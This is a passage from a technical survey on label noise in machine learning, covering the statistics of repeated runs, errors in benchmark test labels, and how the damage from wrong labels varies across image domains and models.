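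None of these experiments tests wrong labels in contexts with hundreds of examples. Liu doubled the number of uniform labels to 16 for one small model, and the model's accuracy stayed at 0%. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) did use hundreds of examples, but Krishna Kumar cites their work as evidence that smaller models still struggle to override label meanings, while Liu cites it as evidence that long contexts can overcome biases.

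TabPFN, the model for tables, coped with 30% wrong labels when it had thousands of labelled rows, so a model can in principle average out label errors over a long context. If a language model can do the same, more examples should reduce the harm from scattered errors, but not when most of the examples similar to a query have the same wrong label.

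## How to read averages over repeated runs

Papers on wrong labels often report results in the form "58.0 ± 1.2, mean of three runs". Scores vary between runs because the random choices in each run differ. A difference between scores with clean and noisy labels means little unless it is large compared with this random variation, and three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation.

### What the number after ± means

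Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6, a model with 36 billion parameters, to reason in Greek. They trained it three times and changed only the random seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a mean of 73.8. A paper could put any of these figures after the ±:

- **Standard deviation.** This measures how far individual runs scatter around the mean. For n runs with scores xᵢ and mean x̄, it is s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1)), which is 4.4 here.
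- **Standard error.** This measures the uncertainty of the mean itself. It is s/√n, or 2.5 here.
- **Half the width of a 95% confidence interval.** The interval runs from x̄ − ts/√n to x̄ + ts/√n. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the long-run mean. Here the half-width is 10.9, so the interval runs from 62.9 to 84.7.

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution. It is close to 2 with many runs and much larger with few, because few runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With three runs, t is 4.30 and 4.30/√3 is 2.48, so the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus about 2.5 standard deviations.

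| Number of runs | Multiplier t | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 |

Two extra runs therefore halve the interval. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which they don't if some runs fail completely.

The standard deviation, the figure after the ±, can also be small by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a 95% interval for it that ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs per method are therefore far too few to show that one method's results vary less than another's.

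To detect a true difference Δ between two methods, each method needs about

n = 2((1.96 + 1.28)s/Δ)²

runs. This allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and gives a 90% chance of finding a real difference. With a standard deviation of 4.4, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs per method, and one of 3.2 points needs about 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could afford neither. Before they tested the seeds, they had built five more training sets to fix what looked like a problem with their data. All the differences they had been interpreting were smaller than the 7.7 points between their best and worst seeds.

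### What changes between runs

Repeating an experiment reveals only the variation from choices that the researchers make anew each time.

| Choice that can vary | What stays hidden if it is fixed |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and order of the training data | Luck in training, including runs that fail |
| Which labels to flip | Whether these particular mistakes did unusual harm |
| Which examples to use for fine-tuning or as context | How much the result depends on a lucky sample |
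| Which test questions to ask | Whether the result holds for other questions |
| Random choices while the model writes an answer | Variation between answers from the same model |

Running five seeds on the same 16 training examples provides a lot of evidence about results with those examples but little about results with others. Which labels are flipped also matters most in small sets.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* shows that the variation between runs shrinks with more training data. It fine-tunes Laya, a model that picks an answer from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. With 564 training rows, two runs with different seeds differed by 2.3 points. With all 2,818 rows, four runs differed by about 0.1 points.

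When 10% of the labels in the full set were wrong, accuracy changed by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. This compares one noisy run with one clean run on the same 1,065 test items, so the interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of test items. It doesn't include how much the result might vary with another seed or another set of flipped labels. The clean runs suggest that the seed matters little at this size, but it might matter more when labels are noisy.

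When models write their answers, random sampling can add to the variation from training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports how harmful the answers were from models that were each fine-tuned five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. At a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from the writing, any remaining variation comes from training. At higher temperatures, both sources contribute.

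Keeping some random choices the same can help when comparing two conditions. Suppose three clean runs score 70, 75 and 80%, and three runs with wrong labels score 68, 73.5 and 77.5%. If the runs share no random choices, the 95% interval for the average loss runs from −9 to +13 points, which is too wide to be useful. If each noisy run used the same examples, initial weights and data order as the corresponding clean run, the losses are 2, 1.5 and 2.5 points. The interval is then 0.8 to 3.2 points, because the variation that paired runs share cancels out. The comparison still requires several pairs, each with different random choices.

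### Did a little noise help GEOM?

Braccaioli and colleagues reported that GEOM, their image model, improved when two labels in each context of 25 were wrong during meta-training. They compared this noise to regularization, which restrains training to help a model deal with new data. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 points over the 30 datasets.

Most of the average gain came from a single vehicle dataset, number 44309, where accuracy rose from 51.5 to 58.9%. The mean gain over the other 29 datasets was 0.06 points, and the median change over all 30 was less than 0.05 points. Accuracy rose on 16 datasets and fell on 14. If rises and falls were equally likely, accuracy would rise on at least 16 of 30 datasets 43% of the time.

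The starting score of that dataset looks too low. The table shows GEOM's accuracy on it in several conditions.

| Training and context labels | Accuracy on dataset 44309 |
|---|---|
| Clean throughout | 51.5 ± 2.4 |
| 2 of 25 wrong at inference | 57.8 ± 2.0 |
| 6 of 25 wrong at inference | 53.4 ± 0.8 |
| 2 of 25 wrong in meta-training | 58.9 ± 1.7 |
| 6 of 25 wrong in meta-training | 55.2 ± 3.0 |
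| Clean, with the 30 datasets presented one after another (seven schedules) | 57.2 to 62.4 |

On this dataset, the model scored six points higher with two wrong labels in the context than with none, and it also scored higher with six wrong labels than with none. Training on clean labels one dataset after another also gave higher scores than the clean score here, whichever schedule the researchers used. Two wrong labels shouldn't improve accuracy by six points, so the three clean runs may have been unlucky on this dataset. If the true clean score is about 58%, the average gain over all 30 datasets shrinks to less than 0.1 points.

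GEOM doesn't define the ± in its table captions, but if it is a standard deviation, an ordinary t-test on this dataset alone gives a p-value of 0.012. If the noise had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur 1.2% of the time. That would be fairly convincing if the researchers had picked this dataset in advance, but among 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one result this extreme is 30%. At the usual 5% threshold, 30 tests produce an average of 1.5 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 79%.

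A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 30 datasets, this lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.17%, and the p-value of this result is far above that. If the ± is a standard error, the p-value is 6%, which is above even the uncorrected threshold.

Another approach is to treat the 30 changes as a sample. Their standard deviation is 2.0 points, so the standard error of their mean is 0.36 and the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to +1.0. This interval describes how the average might change with a different set of similar datasets, but the real uncertainty is probably greater. Each run trains one model and tests it on all 30 datasets, so an unusually good model raises many scores at once. The 90 scores per condition therefore come from only three trained models. Averaging the 30 scores within each run and comparing the three averages from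 each condition would account for this.

More runs show whether the result for these datasets was luck, while more datasets show whether it extends to other tasks. Adding datasets can also reveal large differences that are lost in an average, as with the 17 datasets in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. For GEOM, the differences between datasets may be mostly luck. If the ± is a standard deviation, variation between runs alone would give the 30 changes a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with the actual figure of 1.5 when dataset 44309 is excluded.

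The evidence doesn't establish that light noise in meta-training helps, but it suggests that any harm is small. GEOM's main result is much more secure. With 12 of the 25 context labels wrong at inference, accuracy fell by at least 7.5 points on all 21 datasets in the earlier comparison, which is hard to attribute to chance variation across three runs.

### Runs that fail

The average of several runs may not be close to the score of any one of them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs had a mean of 73.8, but two scored close to 76 and the third scored almost eight points lower. In that third run, the model also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

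Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. In one task, RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. RTE appears in two collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE. Average accuracy was 84.0% on the GLUE version but 69.6% on the SuperGLUE version, where the standard deviation was 18.2 points. (The paper calls this figure a variance, but its formula is for a standard deviation.) Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3% would produce this mean and standard deviation. If that is what happened, the model learned the task well in three runs and not at all in the other two.

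Label noise can cause the same pattern. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Llama-2's accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong ranged from 27% to 96% across three seeds. Noise could lower a mean by making more runs fail or by lowering the accuracy of every run. If a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 50%, an increase in failed runs from 5% to 30% lowers the mean from 88% to 78%, although the successful runs are as good as before. A developer could avoid most of that loss by training several times and keeping the model that does best on a validation set. If noise instead lowers every run by ten points, training again won't help.

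An average over three runs often includes no failed runs, even if the model sometimes fails. If one run in five fails, there is a 51% chance that none of the three does, and the reported mean will be high with a small standard deviation. At that rate, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

### What wrong scoring labels do to the average

More runs reduce random error, but they do nothing about errors in the test labels, because every run is marked against the same ones. Let a be the model's true accuracy, K the number of classes and r the share of scoring labels that are wrong. Assume that the errors are symmetric and independent of the model's answers. The model can then gain a mark in two ways:

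- Its answer and the scoring label are both correct, with probability a(1 − r).
- Its answer and the scoring label are both wrong and happen to name the same class, with probability (1 − a)r/(K − 1).

The measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r/(K − 1).

With five classes and 10% of the scoring labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 80% gets a measured accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1/4 = 72.5%. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, three runs give a confidence interval of 72.5 ± 2.5 and a hundred runs give 72.5 ± 0.2. More runs narrow the interval but do not correct the 7.5-point error caused by the wrong labels.

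The errors also shrink differences between models, by a factor of 1 − rK/(K − 1). In this example the factor is 0.875, so if wrong training labels lower true accuracy from 80% to 70%, the measured loss is only 8.75 points. With two classes and the same error rate, it would be 8 points. A noisy test set can therefore make a model look less sensitive to wrong training labels than it is.

Under these assumptions, the better model still gets the higher score if r is below (K − 1)/K. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derived the same formula in terms of error instead of accuracy. They used it to argue that a noisy validation set can show when to stop training. The method also worked in their experiments with other kinds of noise, for which the theory does not guarantee this.

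*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that, even under some class-dependent noise, a classifier with the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest possible accuracy on clean ones. But accuracy on noisy labels can still rank two imperfect models in the wrong order. Suppose ten of the 100 items in a test set are mislabelled. Model A correctly answers 85 of the other 90 and all ten mislabelled items, so its true accuracy is 95% and its measured accuracy is 85%. Model B correctly answers 86 of the 90 and repeats all ten wrong labels, so its true accuracy is 86% and its measured accuracy is 96%.

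The formula can also mislead when the wrong labels are mostly on hard items. Suppose a two-class test is half easy and half hard. The model gets every easy item right and 60% of the hard ones, and 20% of the hard items have wrong labels. Its true accuracy is 80% and the overall error rate is 10%, for which the formula predicts a score of 74%. The actual score is 78%. Using the formula in reverse to correct that score would give 85%, five points too high. If a(x) and r(x) are the model's accuracy and the error rate for input x, and the errors are otherwise symmetric, the difference from the formula is

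−(K/(K − 1)) × Cov(a(x), r(x)),

where Cov is the covariance. It is negative when labels are less reliable on items that the model finds hard, so the measured accuracy is higher than predicted.

### Errors in today's test sets

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used a complete human relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. A different relabelling found 15.7%, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. Wrong labels were much more common among the images that were hardest for models. In one group of 66 classifiers, 61% of the images that every classifier got wrong had a wrong label.

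Wrong labels are a problem for benchmarks that keep only the examples on which models fail, because a mislabeled example looks just like a difficult one. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. But scoring models against the corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places.

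The effect was much larger in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts check the questions, answers and grading of six benchmarks. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by specialists, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the corrected version has 116 questions instead of 202, and the experts reviewed only questions that this model had failed on every attempt in separate runs, so removing flawed ones was almost certain to raise its score. The rise from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, is more convincing because 49 of the 50 questions were kept, though the experts had also clarified some of them.

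*From Small to Large* (2026) found a smaller effect on medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer key for 612 questions, and 125 were flagged as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or open to another answer. Removing those questions raised the scores of all 12 models by two to three points and left their order unchanged, except for two models that had been tied.

Wrong test labels can affect some methods' scores more than others. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares systems that decide which meaning a word has in a sentence. Rescoring the same predictions with improved labels raised the scores of large language models by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but those of systems trained for the task by only 0.3 to 0.7. The old labels had made the trained systems look better by comparison. This matters when comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning, because a fine-tuned model may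 learn the annotators' habits from its training data and then get credit for repeating their mistakes on the test.

RVL-CDIP, the benchmark of scanned documents, is an extreme case. About 9% of its documents either belong in another category or fit none of the 16, not counting those that fit more than one. If the test set has the same error rate, a perfect model would score only about 91%, assuming the errors were independent of its answers. To reach the best reported accuracy, 98.8%, a model would have to reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

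Larson and Leach found two reasons why models can do this. First, the errors follow patterns that recur in the training and test data. For example, 84% of the wrongly labelled letters that they could assign to another category were memos. Second, 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A standard test on RVL-CDIP would therefore make learning from wrong labels look almost harmless.

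Averaging over several benchmarks doesn't necessarily help either, because some share the same errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes from GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU-Pro (a general knowledge test) reappeared in later benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many variants.

### What a good report contains

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* is a useful example because it states how many seeds each result is based on, what stayed fixed, and which planned runs there was no time for. A second language model checked the test labels and disagreed with 3.5% of them. On those items, Laya's answer differed from the official label 39.9% of the time, compared with 12.2% elsewhere, so some of Laya's apparent mistakes may be correct answers. The paper's main weakness is that it has only one run at each noise level.

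A report on an experiment with wrong labels should include:

- **The noise.** Its true rate and type, whether it is in the training targets or the context, and whether the same labels stay wrong throughout training.
- **Every run.** The individual scores, including failed runs. If the researchers exclude a run, they should give the reason and say whether they set the rule beforehand.
- **The meaning of ±.** Whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and which random choices changed between runs.
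- **The difference itself.** An interval for the gap between clean and noisy labels, with paired runs where possible. Separate intervals for the two conditions can overlap even when the difference is real.
- **Every dataset.** Separate results for each one, the number of comparisons, and the main comparison chosen in advance.
- **The scoring labels.** An estimate of how many are wrong, from people who check a random sample and not just the model's failures. Guo recommends reporting accuracy on corrected labels next to the original figure.

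## How far the damage depends on the domain

The average drops in performance that wrong labels cause in GEOM, the meta-trained image model, combine results from ten domains, from large animals to text characters. The drops vary widely, partly because GEOM performs much better in some domains even with correct labels. After a correction for this, datasets from the same domain can still differ as much as datasets from different domains. The clearest pattern is that performance drops more on datasets where GEOM already performs poorly.

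### GEOM's losses in ten domains

Each domain has three datasets. The table shows their average accuracy with clean labels and the number of percentage points lost to noise. The figures in brackets give the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance. Chance is 20% because every task has five classes. The test with 12 wrong labels at inference covers seven domains.

| Domain | Clean accuracy | 12 of 25 wrong in meta-training | 6 of 25 wrong at inference | 12 of 25 wrong at inference |
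|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals | 95.9 | 4.0 (5%) | 4.1 (5%) | 25.8 (34%) |
| Manufacturing | 87.1 | 1.3 (2%) | 4.3 (6%) | 24.6 (37%) |
| Remote sensing | 83.7 | 4.6 (7%) | 6.4 (10%) | – |
| Small animals | 70.9 | 5.8 (11%) | 8.2 (16%) | 23.7 (47%) |
| Human actions | 70.5 | 10.1 (20%) | 7.3 (14%) | 24.1 (48%) |
| Vehicles | 65.0 | 10.6 (23%) | 5.1 (11%) | – |
| Plant diseases | 64.1 | 6.4 (15%) | 6.3 (14%) | 17.1 (39%) |
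| Text characters | 63.9 | 8.8 (20%) | 8.1 (18%) | 21.6 (49%) |
| Plants | 62.0 | 7.3 (17%) | 5.9 (14%) | 17.3 (41%) |
| Microscopy | 45.5 | 5.5 (22%) | 4.5 (18%) | – |

With 12 wrong labels in each training context, scores fell by about one point in manufacturing and about ten points in human actions and vehicles. The true loss in manufacturing may be closer to two points, because scores on one of its datasets were higher after noisy training than after clean training, probably by luck.

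Losses in points can be misleading when clean scores differ. With 12 wrong labels at inference, accuracy on one plant dataset fell from 35.4 to 27.8%, a loss of 7.6 points but half of its lead over chance. Accuracy on one of the large-animal datasets fell from 96.5 to 72.6%, which is three times as many points but less than a third of its lead.

The correction changes the order of the domains. With 12 wrong labels at inference, the large-animal domain lost the most points but the smallest share, while text characters and human actions lost the largest shares. For noise in meta-training, the correction moves microscopy from seventh place to second.

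The voting model described earlier shows why the share is the better measure at inference. If GEOM matches the query to the right class with probability *a*, and the context labels give that class its right name with probability *v*, the formula for its accuracy can be rearranged as

accuracy − 1/5 = (5/4)(a − 1/5)(v − 1/5).

Wrong context labels lower *v* but not *a*, so the share lost is (5/4)(1 − v), regardless of how well GEOM recognises the images. If GEOM used its context labels the same way in every domain, every domain would lose the same share. With 12 wrong labels, that share would be 31% if GEOM took a vote among five labels and 60% if it copied a single label. The measured shares range from 34% to 49%, so GEOM comes close to a full vote on large animals but not on human actions or text characters.

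Shares become unreliable when the clean score is close to chance. One microscopy dataset scored 32.4 ± 2.8 over three runs, so small random differences in the clean runs could change its share considerably.

### Differences within a domain

With 12 wrong labels at inference, the three manufacturing datasets lost 27, 37 and 50% of their lead over chance, a wider range than that of the domain averages. With 12 wrong labels in meta-training, one plant dataset lost 5% and the other two lost 32 and 34%.

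Grouping the datasets by domain accounts for 50% of the variance in these shares at inference and 56% in meta-training. Random groups of three would account for about 30% on average. Knowing the domain therefore helps only a little in predicting the damage, and a single unusual dataset can determine where a domain ranks.

Several properties of a dataset could explain the remaining differences in damage. In experiments with wrong labels, researchers have varied the number of examples, the pretraining and the type of mistake. But the evidence on difficulty and the number of classes comes only from comparing datasets that also differ in other ways.

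### Difficulty of the task

Datasets with higher clean accuracy tend to lose a smaller share to wrong labels. The correlation between clean accuracy and the share lost is −0.76 across the 21 datasets tested with 12 wrong labels at inference, and −0.82 across all 30 datasets for noise in meta-training. Chance variation in the clean runs can't explain these correlations, because a clean score that is too low by chance makes the loss look smaller, which would push the correlation toward positive.

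GEOM may rely on fewer of its context labels in harder datasets, as the comparison with the vote suggested. But nobody has made a dataset harder while keeping everything else the same, so the cause may be some other difference between the datasets.

A study of medical images seems to contradict this pattern. In *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) compared datasets of skin conditions, chest X-rays, bone X-rays, tissue slides and fetal ultrasound. They merged the classes of each dataset into three groups and trained a small image network on 7,000 images at a time, with some of the training labels wrong.

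The skin dataset, DermNet, was the hardest of the five. The network scored worst on it whether the datasets were matched on number of classes or on training size, and its classes were the least well separated. Yet DermNet was the most robust to noise, and the chest X-ray dataset was the least robust.

Khanal and colleagues point out that DermNet had less room to fall because its clean score was low. Their measure of robustness uses the drop in F1 and doesn't adjust for chance, so it can produce the same reversal as GEOM's losses in points. Among language models, GPT-J was likewise barely sensitive to wrong labels on pairs of medical questions because it performed at about chance level even with correct labels.

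### Number and similarity of classes

In theory, symmetric noise does less harm when it is spread over more classes. At a noise rate of 60%, a chest X-ray in a three-class dataset has a 40% chance of keeping its correct label and a 30% chance of getting each of the two wrong ones. With DermNet's original 23 classes, an image still has a 40% chance of keeping its correct label, but a less than 3% chance of getting each wrong one.

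GEOM's results can't show whether the number of classes explains the differences between datasets, since all its tasks have five classes. Khanal and colleagues also kept the number constant, and robustness still differed between their datasets, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. However, merging classes doesn't make datasets equivalent. One of DermNet's three groups contains melanoma, hair loss and nail fungus, which look little alike.

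Experiments with CLIP cover a wider range of domains. CLIP is a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. It classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a pug" and picking the class whose phrase fits best. Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a new task by replacing the words around the class name with a few trainable vectors, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A wrong label in the training data pushes these vectors toward the wrong class.

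Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, report results for six datasets with 16 training examples per class, averaged over three runs. They give no scores for clean labels, so the table uses accuracy at 12.5% noise as the starting point. The last two columns show how much of the lead over chance accuracy was lost at 50% noise. The results are for ordinary prompt learning, without any remedy for noise.

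| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy at 12.5% symmetric noise | Share lost, symmetric noise | Share lost, asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100 | 86.4 | 18% | 42% |
| Flowers | 102 | 88.9 | 21% | 52% |
| Human actions | 101 | 69.0 | 28% | 50% |
| Satellite scenes | 10 | 76.5 | 36% | 53% |
| Pets | 37 | 76.5 | 40% | 51% |
| Textures | 47 | 56.0 | 40% | 49% |

Under symmetric noise, accuracy fell least on the three datasets with about 100 classes, as the theory suggests. But with 16 examples per class, these datasets also had about 1,600 training images each, compared with 160 for the satellite scenes. All the classes share the same trainable vectors, so the extra images may have helped as much as the extra classes.

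Asymmetric noise almost removed the differences between the datasets. *Model the Annotation, Not the Noise* (Geng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes this noise as errors towards similar classes. If most of a class's errors go to one other class, the wrong label becomes about as common as the right one at a noise rate of 50%, so in theory the loss should be about half in any domain. The two papers give identical figures for ordinary prompt learning on the five datasets they share, so they are not independent confirmations.

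Similar classes are harder to tell apart even when the labels are correct. Braccaioli and colleagues tested versions of GEOM on tasks that mixed classes from different datasets, and accuracy was above 91%, although the models may have trained on some of those classes. They didn't repeat this test with wrong labels. Doing so would show whether similarity also affects how much wrong labels reduce accuracy.

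### Amount of training data

Geng, Li and colleagues varied the number of examples per class on the satellite scenes under symmetric noise. They used their own method, VisPrompt, which lets the content of each image influence the trainable vectors.

| Examples per class | Accuracy at 12.5% noise | Accuracy at 50% noise | Points lost | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 28.3 | 14.8 | 45% |
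| 2 | 57.0 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 64% |
| 4 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 18.0 | 29% |
| 8 | 76.1 | 58.5 | 17.7 | 27% |
| 16 | 82.8 | 67.7 | 15.1 | 21% |

With one example per class, the model lost about as many points as with 16, but more than twice as large a share of its original score. This is good evidence that more examples reduce the damage, because the dataset and method stayed the same. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper gives the result for 16 examples at 62.5% noise as 59.2% in one table and 63.5% in another.

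More examples also helped at 75% noise, the highest rate, raising accuracy from 19.4% with one example per class to 36.4% with 16. Accuracy stayed low even though the correct label was still three times as common as any single wrong one.

GEOM always had five examples per class when its labels were noisy, so the number of examples can't explain why its results differed between domains. The datasets did differ in their share of meta-training, because Braccaioli and colleagues drew tasks from each dataset in proportion to its size. The three text-character datasets supplied about half of all tasks, while the smallest datasets supplied about 0.5% each.

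Dataset size may affect how much damage noise in meta-training does. Nine datasets were so small that only five of their classes were left for testing. With 12 wrong labels in each training context, accuracy above chance fell by an average of 27% on these nine, compared with 11% on the other 21. With the same number of wrong labels at inference, the average falls were almost equal, at 44% and 43%, although only five of the nine were in that test.

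The small datasets were also harder on average, which could explain part of the difference. But two vehicle datasets had almost the same clean accuracy, 72.2 and 71.2%. The one with 157 training classes lost 4.8 points to noise in meta-training, and the one with 16 lost 17.0. Perhaps GEOM needs more training on a type of image when its training contexts are noisy. Giving each dataset an equal share of the training tasks would test this.

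### Coverage in pretraining

GEOM's image features come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but the domains that overlap with ImageNet didn't consistently lose less to wrong labels. Braccaioli and colleagues compared the class names and found an overlap of more than 50% for large animals, which fits the idea that familiar images protect a model. They also found significant overlap for remote sensing, which lost little, and for human actions, which lost a lot. Manufacturing, which wasn't among the domains they singled out for overlap, lost the least in meta-training.

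Shared class names are a crude measure of coverage, since a satellite image of a harbour looks very different from a photograph of one. Classifying images in manufacturing datasets depends largely on simple visual features, which ResNet-50 may capture well without having learned the classes.

Whether meta-training covered a domain affects accuracy with clean labels. When Braccaioli and colleagues left all large animals out of meta-training, accuracy on them averaged 71% instead of 96%, although the two tests used partly different classes. When they replaced ResNet-50 with CLIP's image network in the same kind of test, accuracy rose from 42% to 74% on one vehicle dataset but fell from 78% to 45% on a plant-disease dataset. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the domain. They did not run either comparison with wrong labels.

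Khanal and colleagues made 50 to 80% of the training labels wrong in each of their medical datasets. They compared eight ways to pretrain the network on the dataset's own images without using the labels, and combined each with two training methods designed for noisy labels.

Contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, worked best on all five datasets. Without pretraining, the network never predicted some classes in the chest X-rays and the skin images. Pretraining removed this problem for the X-rays and greatly reduced it for the skin images. But two methods that taught the network to generate images gave worse results than no pretraining, so exposure to a domain's images isn't enough to improve results.

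Pretraining on ImageNet beat pretraining on the skin images, probably because the skin images are ordinary colour photographs like those in ImageNet. For fetal ultrasound, which looks very different from ImageNet, pretraining on the dataset's own images worked better, even though there were only about 7,000 of them. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining data should cover the target domain when labels are noisy, but it applies only to symmetric errors. When images were mislabelled as related classes, good features no longer guaranteed robustness.

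Experiments with CLIP suggest that a model can also lose the benefit of its existing knowledge. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, give two main reasons for the robustness they found. The fixed class names limit how far wrong labels can shift the trainable vectors, and CLIP's pretrained representations already provide strong knowledge about images. They also improved CLIP by training its prompt on its own imperfect predictions.

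Geng, Li and colleagues found ordinary prompt learning much less robust than VisPrompt. As symmetric noise rose from 12.5% to 75%, accuracy on pets fell from 76.5% to 24.6% with ordinary prompt learning, but only from 89.9% to 87.1% with VisPrompt. On satellite scenes, however, VisPrompt's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 36.4%.

The researchers note that language offers relatively little guidance for satellite images, where textures and structures matter more. CLIP may know pet breeds well enough to resist the wrong labels when the training method preserves that knowledge. Its accuracy before fine-tuning would show how much of the pets result comes from that knowledge. The satellite dataset also had fewer training images (160 versus 592), so CLIP's prior knowledge of each domain isn't the only possible explanation for the difference.

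GEOM, by contrast, was robust to label noise on satellite images. Its meta-training included about 100 remote-sensing classes, whereas CLIP could be adapted only with the few labelled examples of the new task. Wrong labels in the same domain can therefore harm one model much more than another.

### The mistakes people make

GEOM's experiment put the same number of artificial errors into every domain. In practice, the number and pattern of errors also depend on the domain. For example, radiologists may confuse two lung infections. Sellers in an online shop habitually make the same labeling mistakes, which did nearly four times as much harm as random errors.

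Khanal and colleagues imitated such differences by letting labels change only within groups of related classes. In the chest X-rays, "COVID-19" and "other infection" could be swapped, but "normal" always stayed correct. At a noise rate of 50%, the labels therefore can't be used to tell the two infections apart. In the largest group of skin conditions, each class has 11 possible wrong labels, so at the same rate the correct label is still 11 times as likely as any one of them.

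The same stated rate can also produce different shares of wrong labels in different domains. Normal images, which keep their correct labels, make up almost a third of the X-ray training set, so a rate of 50% for the two infections makes only about 34% of all the labels wrong. Comparing domains at the same stated rate would therefore mix the effect of the images with that of the rules for adding wrong labels.

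Knowing which classes people tend to confuse can help. SACP, a method from Geng, Bao and colleagues, estimates likely confusions from CLIP's knowledge of the classes and from the individual images. On textures with half the labels wrong, removing the part based on class meanings lowered accuracy by 0.5 points under symmetric noise and by 3.2 points when the wrong labels were similar classes. On pets with half the labels changed to similar classes, SACP reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 38.7% for ordinary prompt learning.

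On Food101N, a set of food photographs with naturally occurring label errors from the web, SACP reached 77.5% accuracy with four training examples per class and 77.8% with 32. NLPrompt, a competing method, improved from 70.6% to 76.9%. The extra examples therefore helped NLPrompt much more than SACP, even though the domain and the source of the errors were the same. Without a run on corrected labels, however, these scores don't show how much the label errors reduced accuracy.
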